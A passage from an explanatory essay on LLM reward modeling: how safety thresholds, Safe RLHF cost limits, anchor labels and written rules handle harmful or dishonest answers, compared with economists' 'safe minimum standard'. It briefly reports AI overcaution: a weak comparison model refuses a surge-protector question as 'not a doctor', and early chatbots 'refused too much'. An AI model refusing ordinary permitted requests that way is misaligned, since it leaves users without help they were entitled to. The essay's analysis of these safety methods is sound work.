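The version without diminishing gains doubles negative scores and leaves positive ones unchanged. It lost some of the gain in harmlessness but was more helpful, so most of the benefit may come from the extra penalty rather than the logarithm.

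The comparison model was also weak. When asked how to check a surge protector, it answered that it didn't understand the question and was not a doctor. Beating such a model is easier than improving a good one. The evaluation also used no human raters.

Even a strong floor can't correct a wrong score. If annotators miss an invented dose in an answer and the reward model gives that answer +1 for honesty, the answer is above the threshold and gets no penalty. A floor therefore helps only with lapses that the reward model detects but underweights.

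### A score without a zero

A threshold of 0 also needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores don't have, since only differences between them matter. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score doesn't affect training on a plain sum, but it changes the effect of a floor. The scores −3 and +3 become 7 and 13, both above the threshold, and the transformation turns them into 2.08 and 2.64. The shift reduces the gap between the transformed scores of the harmful and harmless answers from 7.39 to 0.56.

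Because comparisons don't put different prompts on a common scale, a score of 0 might mean "barely acceptable" for a question about medicine and "excellent" for a poem. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one that gave the best results, so it doesn't mark where answers become harmful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises developers to add a separate calibration step before using these scores to block unsafe answers.

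In May 2026, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, showed how outside labels can fix the scale. Their reward model gives each answer an average score $r$ and a spread $s$, which represents disagreement between people. Comparisons alone can't determine the level of the scores or their scale. The researchers therefore add two labels per answer, stating whether it exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values at which a standard normal distribution reaches the shares of people who say yes, then

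$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "good", and 84% of people call an answer acceptable while 50% call it good. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the answer has an average score of 2 and a spread of 2. With only one threshold, an answer with a higher average and a wider spread could get the same share of yes votes.

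The labels improved the reward models in most tests. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the labels. Training with half of the labels gave nearly the same benefit. But on a second benchmark, one of the models trained with labels scored slightly lower than the ordinarily trained model, at 58.2% against 59.3%.

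These labels would not yet make a good minimum standard for safety. They came from another reward model or from AI judges, and they measured general quality. The thresholds were also fixed percentiles of the scores. If "bad" means the lowest fifth, a fifth of answers will be bad even if all of them are honest, and the cutoff will fall if all the answers become less honest. To set a minimum standard for honesty, a developer would need people to judge individually whether each answer is honest enough to give to a user.

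### Limits on average harm

Another approach sets a limit on harm directly. In Safe RLHF, developers train a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, training then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit $d$ on the average cost:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

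In practice, the program maximises $r - \mu(c - d)$ and adjusts $\mu$ during training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the average cost exceeds the limit, $\mu$ rises and harm counts for more in the next update. The weight on safety rises when safety is scarce, as a price does, and the developer doesn't have to collect new comparisons each time. She has to decide how much harm to allow, but she doesn't need to know how much safety is worth relative to helpfulness.

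A limit on average harm can still allow rare dangerous answers. If a safe answer has a harm score of −1, a dangerous one has a score of 50 and the average must not exceed 0, a chatbot meets the limit with one dangerous answer in 51. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers limit the average because a limit on every answer would be too hard to enforce with neural networks. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods with stricter limits, including one that guarantees with high confidence that the model meets them.

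The cost model also needs a fixed reference point. Josef Dai and colleagues, who introduced Safe RLHF, had annotators compare answers and also label each one safe or unsafe, so that a cost of zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones. This is closer to a true minimum standard than a percentile threshold is. It still depends on annotators noticing the harm, and a developer who wanted to limit dishonesty would need a cost model for that too.

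### Rules and written principles

Some rules don't need comparisons. A developer could require every dose in an answer to match the source it links to, and have a program check this before the user sees the answer. The rule works equally well for errors too rare to appear in any dataset. But it covers only what its writer foresaw, so an answer with the right adult dose would pass even if the patient is a child.

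Written principles such as "be honest about medicines" cover more cases, but a judge has to apply them. That judge is often an AI, which can miss an invented dose just as a person can.

Principles can also conflict. If a developer wants answers to be both honest and kind, the judge must decide how much kindness makes up for a small omission. Always ranking honesty first avoids that question, but then a trivial inaccuracy outweighs any amount of kindness. Rules therefore suit serious, easily defined lapses, and comparisons remain useful for the many choices between acceptable answers.

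### The safe minimum standard

Economists proposed a similar division of labour for nature. In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, who in 1947 had suggested using surveys to value public goods, put forward a "safe minimum standard" for resources, such as species, that can't be restored once too little is left. Under this standard, society should keep enough of the resource to stay safely above that level, without first calculating what it is worth. In 1978 Richard Bishop added that society should do so unless the cost is unacceptably large.

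A safe minimum standard shifts the burden of proof to the supporters of a dam, who have to show that saving the species it would destroy would cost too much. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the species' supporters have to show that it is worth more than the dam. Applied to chatbots, the standard would require developers to justify allowing more invented doses in exchange for a friendlier style, however strongly annotators preferred that style.

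The parallel is imperfect because extinction is permanent, while a developer can usually retrain a dishonest chatbot. But retraining can't undo what happens to users in the meantime, so the standard fits advice about medical doses better than film recommendations. Bishop's condition is also useful because constrained training has no equivalent. Training keeps pushing the chatbot to meet the limit even if that makes it nearly useless, so a person has to decide whether the loss of usefulness is acceptable.

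### The height of the floor

That cost can be large. Suppose a developer blocks every answer whose honesty score is below a floor. One answer in 1,000 contains a lapse. Honest answers score 3 on average and answers with a lapse score −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Out of a million answers, she would block:

| Floor | Lapses blocked (of 1,000) | Honest answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 841 | 1,300 |
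| 1 | 977 | 23,000 |
| 2 | 999 | 158,000 |

Raising the floor from 0 to 1 blocks about 160 honest answers for each extra lapse it stops, and raising it from 1 to 2 blocks about 6,300. A developer who chooses the highest floor is implicitly treating one lapse as at least as bad as 6,300 lost answers. That may be right for a lethal dose, but it is absurd for a wrong publication date. She still has to decide how much honesty is worth, but a floor replaces a hidden weight with a number that other people can question.

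At present, the developer usually sets the minimum. She loses customers when her chatbot refuses too much, as some early models did, but others bear much of the harm when it misleads people. She may therefore set the minimum too low, or raise it too far after a scandal. Users have a better sense of how a refusal affects them, but they may not think of the child who takes the medicine or the stranger who reads the fake review.

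A developer could adopt the professional standards that doctors and pharmacists already follow for doses. Where no such standard exists, she could show a representative group of people the last two columns of the table and ask which row they would accept. They would have to know what kind of lapse was involved, and she would probably need a different minimum standard for each kind.
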